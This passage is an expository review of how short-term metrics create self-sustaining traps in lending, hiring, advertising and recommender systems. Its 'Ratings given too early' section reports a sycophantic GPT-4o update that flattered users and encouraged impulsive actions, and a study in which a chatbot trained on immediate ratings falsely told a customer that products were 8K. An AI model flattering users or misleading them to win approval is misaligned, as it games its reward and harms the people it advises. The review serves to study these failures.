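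Coate and Loury assume that people respond to the return on qualifying. They ask whether affirmative action can achieve lasting gains without becoming permanent, and prove that it can leave initially identical groups unequally productive, with employers correctly perceiving the difference. In the hiring example, parity would force the employer to take 76 per cent of B as well. If B is a small minority, the employer loses least by hiring some of its members who clearly failed. An unqualified worker from B then has a good chance of a job, so the return on qualifying stays low. The share of B who qualify rises from 20 to 30, 34 and 37 per cent, and settles at 40. Economists call this a patronising equilibrium, and call it benign if the stereotype disappears.

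Whether the employer can then drop the quota depends on how much an unqualified worker costs it. At a cost of 1, the boundary is one-third. B is above that at 40 per cent, so the employer would accept unclear results without the quota, and B would rise to 60 per cent. If the cost were 2, the boundary would be 50 per cent and B would fall back to 20 per cent.

Imitation can make the outcome worse. Raab and Liu find a patronising equilibrium under demographic parity. In the lending example, suppose A is nearly the whole pool and has settled at a qualification rate of 80 per cent, where the lender accepts about 90 per cent of applicants. B is less qualified, so the lender must use a lower cut-off to accept the same share of its applicants. The lower cut-off makes the advantage of qualifying smaller than its cost. B's qualification rate then falls, which forces the cut-off down further, until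 nobody in B is qualified and the lender still accepts about 90 per cent of the group. Raab and Liu also designed a feedback mechanism that permanently removed the gap between the groups in their simulations.

Liu and colleagues leave incentives out of their model of lending and follow the population for only one step. A borrower's score rises after repayment, falls after default, and stays the same if the loan is refused. As a group's acceptance rate increases from zero, its mean score first rises, because the lender starts with the safest applicants, and later falls as riskier ones default. A fairness rule's effect on the group's mean score therefore depends on the acceptance rate it leads to.

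They tested the rules on credit scores for white and Black Americans, again with a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, so a loan still helps an applicant on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. When a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of repayment, so profit-seeking alone never lowers a group's mean score. Demographic parity did lower the mean score of Black borrowers. They made up 18 per cent of the simulated population, so the common acceptance rate stayed close to the one that suited white borrowers. With a cost ratio of ten, the bank lent so cautiously to everybody that demographic parity did not lower Black borrowers' mean score. Equal opportunity did not lower it at either ratio.

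The result depends on the assumption that default hurts the borrower more than refusal does. If refusal also damaged people's prospects, as in the invented bank's pool, lending below the two-thirds mark might still be better. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules help in more cases when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the bank is already lending that group too little. They suggest dropping the fairness rule and directly maximising the group's improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit, but this requires a reliable estimate of how loans affect people.

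Zhang and colleagues assume that acceptance changes people, and prove that the direction of the change can reverse a rule's effect. When two groups have the same score distributions at each level of qualification but respond differently to decisions, demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap if acceptance gives people a leg up and widen it if acceptance reduces their motivation, though the disadvantaged group stays behind in either case.

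Hiring more people from group B can therefore raise or lower the group's qualification. It raises qualification if the job teaches the skill, but lowers it if people learn the skill to get the job and would now be hired without it. Real selection probably involves both effects, and the balance may differ between a first loan and a place at medical school.

Zhang and colleagues show that if two groups would reach the same qualification rate without a fairness rule, imposing either demographic parity or equal opportunity makes their rates unequal whenever their score distributions differ. If the groups respond identically but unqualified members of one group tend to score lower, demographic parity can overcorrect, leaving the other group with the lower rate. In simulations that began from real credit data and assumed a leg-up effect, demographic parity generally brought repayment rates closer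 together than equal opportunity did.

Sometimes no set of cut-offs can equalise the groups. Each group's long-run qualification rate lies between the rate it reaches if the lender refuses everybody and the rate it reaches if the lender accepts everybody. For the invented bank's pool, this range was 20 to 80 per cent. A second group that responded more weakly, with a range of 5 to 15 per cent, could never catch up through lending decisions alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the long-run rate always rises with direct support that makes people more likely to become or stay qualified after a given decision.

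*Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) simulates a selector that is penalised for unequal selection. In one set of simulations, the gap between groups ended wider than it began under 7 of 20 randomly drawn response patterns. This is not an estimate of how often regulation fails in practice, because nobody knows which response patterns are common among real people.

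A fairer rule can also increase a lender's profit in the long run. Valdrighi and colleagues consider an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point. With the earlier gain of 1 from a repaid loan and loss of 5 from a default, this applicant has a five-in-six chance of repaying. Suppose repayment raises that chance to 90 per cent for the next loan. The second loan then has an expected profit of 0.4, while an applicant who defaults drops below the cut-off and gets no second loan. Accepting the applicant therefore adds about 0.33 to expected later profit. Under these conditions, a rule that gives some weight to the worse-off group earns more than pure profit-seeking once both rules have reshaped their populations. The argument holds only if repaying a loan makes people more likely to repay the next one, rather than just raising their scores.

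*Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* shows that stereotypes about admitted students, rooted in social inequality, can persist when a university ignores group membership. If fewer people in one group have high scores, its members who pass a common cut-off tend to be closer to it, so an observer who knows only a graduate's group will infer a lower average for graduates from that group. Eliminating the stereotype would require a higher admission standard for the disadvantaged group, which conflicts with both equal treatment and equal representation.

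### Outcomes nobody records

In the traps so far, the institution's beliefs about the group are correct. A second kind of trap comes from missing data and needs no change in anyone's behaviour. Predictive policing is the usual example. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) summarises work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on how sending more police to an area at the start leads to more recorded incidents there, which then justify more patrols.

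The feedback between police patrols and crime records can be modelled as an urn. In the simplest version, a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but 60 per cent of past records come from the first. If the police patrol in proportion to records and each patrol discovers equally many incidents, about 60 per cent of new records will also come from the first district, and its average share will stay at 60 per cent however long the process runs. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, the second district will add no new records and its share will shrink towards zero.

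In the proportional version, the police could correct their data by dividing each district's incidents by its share of patrols, which would show equal crime. They couldn't do this for a district with no patrols. A lender with a strict cut-off has the same problem, because it never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how badly retraining can go when a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Every applicant would repay. One in ten has a feature x = +1, and the others have x = −1. The model has a single parameter θ, which cannot be negative, and a larger θ means a more favourable forecast for x = +1 and a less favourable one for x = −1. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best fit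 would be θ = 0, and it would accept all applicants. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only those with x = +1. All of them repay, so the best fit to the available data is the largest θ allowed. The retrained model gives the other 90 per cent of applicants the least favourable forecast it can, and the lender keeps refusing them. Later rounds of retraining cannot correct this, because the lender never sees whether those applicants would repay.

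One proposed remedy uses the repayment rate of applicants just above the cut-off to limit the range of possible repayment chances for those below it. Suppose accepted applicants near the cut-off repay 70 per cent of the time, and a refused applicant's chance of repaying can differ from theirs by at most 15 percentage points. The refused applicant's chance is then between 55 and 85 per cent. The lender retrains its model on known outcomes and, where outcomes are unknown, on a near-worst case within these limits. If ordinary retraining with complete data would converge to a stable model, the models produced this way stay within a bounded distance of it.

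Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. It came closer to the complete-data model than any alternative. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely improved on retraining with accepted applicants only, since the old data also leave out rejected applicants. An estimator that corrects for each applicant's chance of acceptance diverged, probably because a strict cut-off makes that chance zero for some people.

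The method needs to know how sharply repayment can change between similar applicants, and a lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random. Even with that estimate, the lender would only recover the stable model. Complete records would not help group B in the hiring example, because the employer already has the correct figure of 20 per cent.

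### Measured scores, assumed responses

Several of these simulations use real credit data. Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, together with whether people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. These records show how scores differ between groups and how often people with a given score repay, but not what would have happened to the same people if a lender had made the opposite decision. The long-run results depend on that missing information, and the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions.

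Zhang and colleagues simulated their response probabilities because suitable data over time did not exist. They acknowledge that these probabilities can be extremely hard to measure, and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. To support a leg-up effect, they cite research on group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. This research supports the benefits of training alongside a loan much more strongly than the benefits of the loan itself.

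Theory alone does not settle whether a benign or a patronising equilibrium will arise, so Carlin, Kidd and Pot, in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, studied the question in the laboratory, where responses can be observed directly. Such an experiment tests whether people follow the incentives in the model, but the experimenter sets the cost of qualifying and the value of acceptance. It therefore cannot show whether a trap exists in a real labour market, because that depends on the size of those two quantities there.

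A lender could measure part of how people respond to its decisions by following applicants just above and just below its cut-off, who are nearly alike except for the decision. This would help to show whether approval helps people improve their qualifications or weakens their motivation to do so. It would not capture the incentive in Coate and Loury's model, which affects people before they apply and depends on how they expect institutions to treat their group. To measure that incentive, researchers would need to compare populations that face different rules for long enough to change what people decide to learn.

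## What short-term metrics do in deployed products

Online companies can run the long comparisons that are hard to arrange in lending or hiring. They can assign users at random to different versions of a product, keep them there for months and record what they do. But most of these experiments, known as A/B tests, last only days or weeks, and the company then keeps the version with more clicks, more viewing time or better ratings. That version can still lead to a worse long-run state. Users may learn to ignore part of the product, or leave. Producers may start making whatever raises the metric. The company may also collect feedback before the consequences appear.

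Several field studies have found short-term metrics that diverge from later behaviour or from what people say they want. Evidence of a harmful equilibrium is rarer, because researchers also have to show that the bad state sustains itself and that a better one is achievable.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, write advertising revenue as a product of four factors:

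revenue = visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click

Showing more ads immediately raises the second factor. The other three may fall later, as people visit less often or learn to overlook ads, and as advertisers find that their ads no longer work.

Suppose a site adds ads and its revenue immediately rises by 8 per cent. Users' inclination to click then falls gradually towards a level 10 per cent lower, closing 40 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Revenue is 3.7 per cent above its old level after one month, 1.1 per cent above it after two and 0.5 per cent below it after three. A one-month test would therefore favour a change that eventually leaves revenue 2.8 per cent lower.

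Google looked for such learning among users of its search engine. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why simply running an A/B test for longer was not enough. Learned changes in behaviour are small, and seasons or other updates to the system can alter the immediate effect of the ads by more than that. The researchers tried to correct for this with statistical models and found it "basically impossible". They changed the design of the experiment instead, in two ways:

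- **A post-period.** After months of showing two groups different ads, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had learned earlier. The drawback is that no result is available until the treatment ends.
- **A fresh group every day.** One fixed group of browsers received the new ads throughout. Each day, Google also drew a new random group from a large pool that normally received the old ads, and gave it the new ads for that day only. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, but only the fixed group had a history with them. The difference in their click rates measured learning as it happened.

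The second design let the team follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the direction of the change to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Poor ads led to "ads blindness", and good ones made people more willing to click.

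Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business. The company had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click.

Google's users adjusted their attitudes to whatever ads they saw, so they were not trapped. But a company that judged every change by a one-month test could have trapped itself. More ads would always look profitable while users still trusted the ads, so the company would keep adding them, and would add them back after any cut. Google avoided this by changing what it optimised. It built a model that predicts long-term reactions from short-term measurements, and evaluated new changes using those predictions.

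The effect varies in strength across products. Yan and colleagues used the same fresh-group design on LinkedIn, with about a million members in each fixed group. Denser ads made members less willing to click over time, but after three months this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Denser ads generally still brought in more revenue. Most of the learned effects were still changing at that point, especially among members who visited less often.

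### How many users leave

Ads can also drive people away altogether. Pandora, an internet radio service, tested this between June 2014 and April 2016. It assigned almost 35 million listeners each to one of nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The group with the most ads heard 84 per cent more per hour than the group with the fewest.

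By the last month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1 per cent. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or giving up the service, and only 18 per cent came from shorter listening on the days they used it. The effect took 12 to 15 months to stabilise. A 1 per cent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent at the start and 0.07 per cent by the end. A test lasting a month or two could therefore have underestimated the long-term response by a factor of three.

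Even the long-run response was small. Listeners with the most ads heard 38 per cent more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9 per cent less, so by a rough calculation they still heard a third more ads in total. More of them also bought the ad-free subscription. From the short-term result, Pandora would have misjudged the size of the effect but not its direction. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, also found that listening took more than a year to stabilise, whereas subscriptions took less than six months. How long a test needs to run therefore depends on which outcome the company cares about.

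Two studies of Facebook suggest that most users tolerate ads well. Since 2013, the company has kept a small random group of users almost free of ads. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 53,166 people, some from this group and some from the rest, whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a stated sum (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). The researchers carried out a random 2 per cent of the choices, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median sum users required was $31.95 in the group with almost no ads and $31.04 in the rest. This difference was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough to detect one of about $3.18.

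People who saw ads nevertheless spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. A company that measured welfare by time spent would conclude that ads did noticeable harm, but people's own valuations showed no clear harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the valuations, partly because ads may simply send people to other sites. However, their survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days, so it excluded anyone whom ads had already driven away. Five of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, during the research.

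For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that hid 82 per cent of ads for some of them. These users spent only 6 per cent more time on the platform over six weeks, and the effect on overall engagement remained small after 19 weeks. They did not value Facebook more highly. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so people who also used Facebook on their phones would still have seen ads there.

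These findings are closer to Pandora's than they first appear. A 6 per cent rise in use after an 82 per cent cut is about 0.07 per cent for each 1 per cent of ads removed, the same as Pandora's long-run figure. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a figure of 0.094 for the nine-year Facebook experiment. All three effects are small, and Pandora's is notable mainly because it took so long to emerge.

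The quality of ads may matter more than their number. For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. The number of ads stayed the same, but clicks fell and time on the platform was 13 per cent lower in the long run. This agrees with Google's finding that people learn from the quality of the ads they see. A company that fills its pages with poorly matched ads to raise this month's revenue probably risks more than one that shows a few more good ads.

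### What creators make for the ranking

All these experiments randomise users, so they do not measure responses that occur only when the whole platform changes. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge this limit for advertisers and publishers. It also applies to people who write posts and make videos, because they respond to the ranking that most of their audience sees.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) began by examining which existing posts a ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the difference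 between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
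| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, however, the ranking chose posts that people said they wanted less. For tweets overall, it matched their stated preferences slightly better than chronological order did, so time spent and stated preferences diverged for only part of the feed.

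Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided. This part of the study was exploratory, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of the candidate tweets.

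The audit describes one moment, and Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking's effect on attitudes may not last. They cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that those platforms' rankings had no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. But the audit could also understate the long-run effect on content. If people have learned to write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, those posts also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds misses this effect.

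Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this response as a game between creators. Each creator chooses how much quality q to put into a post and how much "gaming" g, such as clickbait or outrage. The platform shows each user the highest-scoring post among those the user would be willing to read. In a simple version, the parts are these:

- engagement: q + g
- benefit to the user: 1 + q − g
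- cost to the creator: q + kg, where k is below 1 because gaming is cheaper than quality

Suppose there are two creators and gaming takes no effort (k = 0). A creator gains 1 from being shown to the user, and the user skips any post whose benefit is negative. Under engagement ranking, both creators add gaming until the user's benefit is zero, so g = 1 + q, and then compete on quality. In equilibrium, each picks q at random between 0 and 1. A creator who puts effort q into quality is then shown with probability q, so every q in this range gives the same expected payoff. Under quality ranking, they compete in the same way without gaming. Under random ranking, they have no reason to make any effort.

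| Ranking | Average quality shown | Average gaming shown | Engagement | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random ranking would in the linear version of their model, if users are equally tolerant of gaming and would get some benefit from a post made with no effort.

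An ordinary A/B test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the platform tried quality ranking on 1 per cent of users. Among the existing posts, the higher-quality one also has more gaming, so both rankings pick the same post and the test shows no difference. Creators would have little reason to change their posts for 1 per cent of the audience. The users' benefit would rise to 1.67 only if the platform switched everybody to quality ranking.

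In this example the platform would lose engagement by switching, so it may have little incentive to do so. That can change when users differ widely in how much gaming they tolerate. Each creator then aims at one type of user and invests little in quality, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. But ranking by engagement always gets the most engagement from any fixed set of posts, so a test on a small share of users would still favour it. Of the content platform models here, this one comes closest to the retraining trap, because the rule that is best for the current data sustains a state that is worse for both the platform and its users.

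Making gaming harder can lower the quality of what users see. If k rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, the average quality shown falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put effort into gaming that they would otherwise have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce this wasted effort by publishing how their ranking works. In some of the model's cases with two types of user, engagement ranking serves users better than random ranking. Quality ranking is an ideal in the model, because platforms often cannot observe quality directly.

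There is little direct evidence that creators behave this way. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data about tweets to test one prediction, that quality and gaming are positively correlated. They measured quality by the number of "favourites" and gaming by perceived anger. The correlation in the engagement feed was weak, at 0.13. Favourites are also a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if angry tweets attracted more of them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) also describes creators as moving towards emotional and sensational formats, and models the recommender, users and creators as one coupled system. A convincing field test would have to change the ranking for entire communities and track what their members produce.

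### Ratings given too early

Chatbot companies often ask users to rate an answer before those users have acted on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

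OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

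The episode is clear evidence that users' immediate approval can be a poor guide to whether a model is good for them. It does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The company saw the problem within days and reversed it, so the episode was not an equilibrium.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolate the timing of feedback more cleanly, using an experiment with shopping advice. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. A chatbot trained on such ratings is therefore rewarded for making people optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a second model to simulate what happens after the user acts on the advice,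 and collects the rating only then. The adviser's words can then affect the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do.

The researchers trained small language models to advise a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot could see the products' features and the customer could not. They scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the customer's requirement
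- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their actual score fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products were 8K, when none were. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the actual score rose together.

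Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the advice on a five-point scale, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the advice again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after outcome | Actual score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
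| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that used them to choose between the two chatbots would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The evidence is strongest for this point and weaker for the method as a general remedy, because a large language model supplied the training ratings and the outcome was a single fact that the researchers could reveal at once. Advice about a career or a relationship may take years to play out, and nobody can reliably simulate that. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need simulations that adapt over time.

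### A state that sustains itself

The clearest field evidence of a self-sustaining state comes from a campaign that went wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform's attempt to reduce its night-time use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a random group of users and compared them with the rest.

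Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to an earlier error in the recommender, which had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and so seldom showed them any. As a result, it collected almost no data that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender went on showing related videos afterwards.

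A hypothetical example shows how such a state could persist. Suppose a recommender revises its estimate for a category only after it has 30 responses from a user in a week. A user who watches 700 videos a week, one in a thousand of them from that category, gives fewer than one response. If a campaign raises the share to one in twenty, the user gives 35. The recommender then learns that the user likes the category and keeps showing it without the campaign.

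This case has the same structure as that of the lender that never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. The system stays in one state under ordinary operation, and a temporary push away from that state has lasting effects. The lasting effect is well supported because the platform chose the treated users at random. The explanation is less certain, since users might instead have formed a habit or enjoyed the novelty. Luo and colleagues argue against these alternatives using changes in which categories the platform showed and differences between users. A few weeks of higher use also do not show that the new state is permanent.

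Luo and colleagues describe the change as an escape from a suboptimal equilibrium, which is fair if the measure is how well videos match users' tastes. But the campaign's own measure was people's sleep, and the old state was probably better for that. The platform was willing to lose some late-night use, but use increased from the first week, so the experiment did not involve a short-term sacrifice.

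A similar loop can keep posts popular even when users' tastes play no part. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulated users who reacted to posts at random, so no post was better than another. When the platform ranked posts by overall popularity, early engagement still predicted later exposure almost perfectly. The link was weaker when the ranking covered only accounts that a user followed, and it disappeared under collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users have liked.

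### Recommenders trained for later rewards

Some platforms already use reinforcement learning to optimise for more than the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a live test on 40 million users of a video service, which compared a reinforcement learning policy with a greedy policy that chose each video for its immediate result (a discount factor of zero). The reinforcement learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent. It optimised the value of a whole session, so its horizon was probably minutes or hours. A session that goes well may make people more likely to return, but it may also just delay their sleep.

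Tests that measure whether people return have found much smaller gains. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-term value of connecting a viewer with a particular creator. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, ran it for 20 per cent of users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. Watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, or about one extra returning user for every 5,000 who would have returned anyway. In an earlier test on a live-streaming feed, the system optimised revenue and raised it by 38.64 per cent. What people do on a platform seems much easier to change than whether they come back.

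Pinterest, a site where people save images for later, has tried rewarding recommendations for what people do afterwards. In a two-month test in 2025 with around 12 million users in each group, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) predicted which saved images people would come back to and used this in ranking. Clicks on revisited images rose by between 0.95 and 1.42 per cent, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes later tests, each three to four weeks long, of rewards based on people's subsequent activity. Pinterest also tracked "successful sessions", a measure of meaningful use that correlates with how often people return. Such a measure is available sooner than retention itself, but a correlation in past data may weaken once a system starts to optimise the measure.

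These tests are short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust, so they could miss a slow decline as well as a slow gain. Retention is also the operator's goal, and it can rise because people find the product more useful or because they find it harder to stop. A system with a long horizon may even increase its reward by changing what its users want. Both RecoMind and the Kuaishou system improved immediate use along with their longer-term targets. They show that platforms can deploy reinforcement learning with a horizon beyond the next click, but neither required the platform to accept worse results first.

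## When giving up short-term utility pays

The video platforms that trained recommenders to optimise for later rewards gained from the start. An operator in a trap usually has to accept a loss first, and a simple inequality shows when that loss is worthwhile.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that staying put earns r_L each period. Investing earns a lower amount, r_I, for T periods and a higher amount, r_H, in every period after that. The discounted totals are:

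- **stay:** r_L/(1 − γ)
- **invest:** [r_I(1 − γᵀ) + r_H γᵀ]/(1 − γ)

Investing is better when

γᵀ > (r_L − r_I)/(r_H − r_I).

The right-hand side is the loss per period divided by the difference between r_H and r_I. With r_L = 1, r_I = −1, r_H = 3 and T = 5, it equals one-half, so γ must exceed about 0.871, which corresponds to a horizon of about eight periods. Without discounting, an operator that stops after N periods earns N by staying and 3N − 20 by investing, so investing earns more only if N is greater than 10.

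The attempt may also fail. If it succeeds with probability p and otherwise returns the operator to r_L, the average p·r_H + (1 − p)·r_L replaces r_H. The table shows how this and other changes affect the example.

| Case | γ must exceed | Undiscounted periods must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.871 | 10 |
| Attempt succeeds half the time, otherwise back to 1 | 0.922 | 15 |
| Attempt succeeds half the time, otherwise down to 0 | 0.956 | 25 |
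| Investment takes ten periods | 0.933 | 20 |
| Better state costs 1 per period to maintain | 0.922 | 15 |
| Better state costs 2 or more per period to maintain | never pays | never pays |

If failure only returns the operator to where it started, a patient enough operator should try even if success is unlikely. If failure leaves it at 0, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one-third, however long the horizon.

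The inequality assumes that the operator's actions can move the system to a better state. It also leaves out the operator's reserves. In the example, the operator has lost 5 by the end of the fifth period, so an operator with reserves of 4 would go bankrupt just before the investment paid off. The operator must also capture the gain. A bank that helps people build a good credit record may lose them to a rival. If it loses half of the improvement this way, γ must again exceed 0.922.

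### When the myopic choice is already the best one

Bellman's equation gives a general test. Let a\* be the action with the highest immediate reward in state s. It is also the best long-term choice if, for every alternative a,

r(s, a\*) − r(s, a) ≥ γ{E[V\*(s′) | a] − E[V\*(s′) | a\*]}.

The left side is the utility the alternative gives up now, and the right side is the utility it gains later. For a weather forecaster, the right side is zero because the forecast does not change the weather. For the invented bank whose pool starts at 60 per cent, it is negative because the most profitable action, lending, also improves the pool. The test can also hold in a bad state, when leaving that state would take too long or give up too much utility, given the operator's discount factor.

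When an operator can adjust its rule by small amounts, the rule that maximises short-term utility is rarely exactly the best one in the long term. For example, if a loan makes an applicant at the lender's break-even point a better customer later, slightly lowering the cut-off pays at any discount factor above zero.

Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 5 and repaying one loan raises the chance of repaying the next by 6.7 percentage points. A lender that offers one further loan to each borrower who repays, and does not discount the profit from it, should lower its cut-off from an 83.3 to an 80.4 per cent chance of repayment. At the lower cut-off, the expected loss on the first loan, 0.18, equals the expected profit on the second.

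Small adjustments like this do not get an operator out of a trap when the system has two basins of attraction, because the population returns to the harmful equilibrium unless it crosses the boundary between the basins.

### A cost that ends and a cost that continues

If the better state has its own basin of attraction, the system stays there without further intervention, so the operator gives up short-term utility only during the transition. Otherwise, the operator must keep giving up utility to hold the system there, and the change is worthwhile only if the better state still provides more utility than the old one after subtracting this ongoing loss.

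An operator that must keep giving up short-term utility to maintain a better population is also tempted to stop. After stopping, it still benefits from that population for a while before the population deteriorates, so a new manager with a short horizon who stops will look successful at first.

Whether giving up short-term utility pays depends on how the population changes. In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) model a society that allocates opportunities such as college places, which can raise the socioeconomic status of recipients and so of their children. Even if the society wants only to maximise its total payoff over the generations, it can be best to favour people of low status over slightly higher-performing people of high status. This preference is temporary or persistent, depending on the structure of the model.

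In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) designed an intervention whose losses are temporary. In their model, a group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. A better reputation makes education cheaper for the group's members, perhaps through better access to resources. Two groups with the same abilities can therefore remain unequal indefinitely, even if employers ignore group membership and judge everyone by their education.

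Hu and Chen split careers into two stages. Employers must hire equal proportions of both groups into a temporary labour market, where workers build up individual records. In the permanent market that follows, employers may hire whoever performs best. The process then runs as follows:

1. More members of the disadvantaged group enter the first stage.
2. Some of them do well, which raises the group's reputation.
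3. Education becomes cheaper for the next generation, so more of its members qualify.
4. Once the groups' reputations are equal, employers who choose freely hire equal proportions anyway, and the rule no longer has any effect.

Here the quota gives people only a chance to compete, and the later reward still depends on performance. This avoids much of the danger Coate and Loury identified, in which people get jobs under a quota whether or not they acquire the skill.

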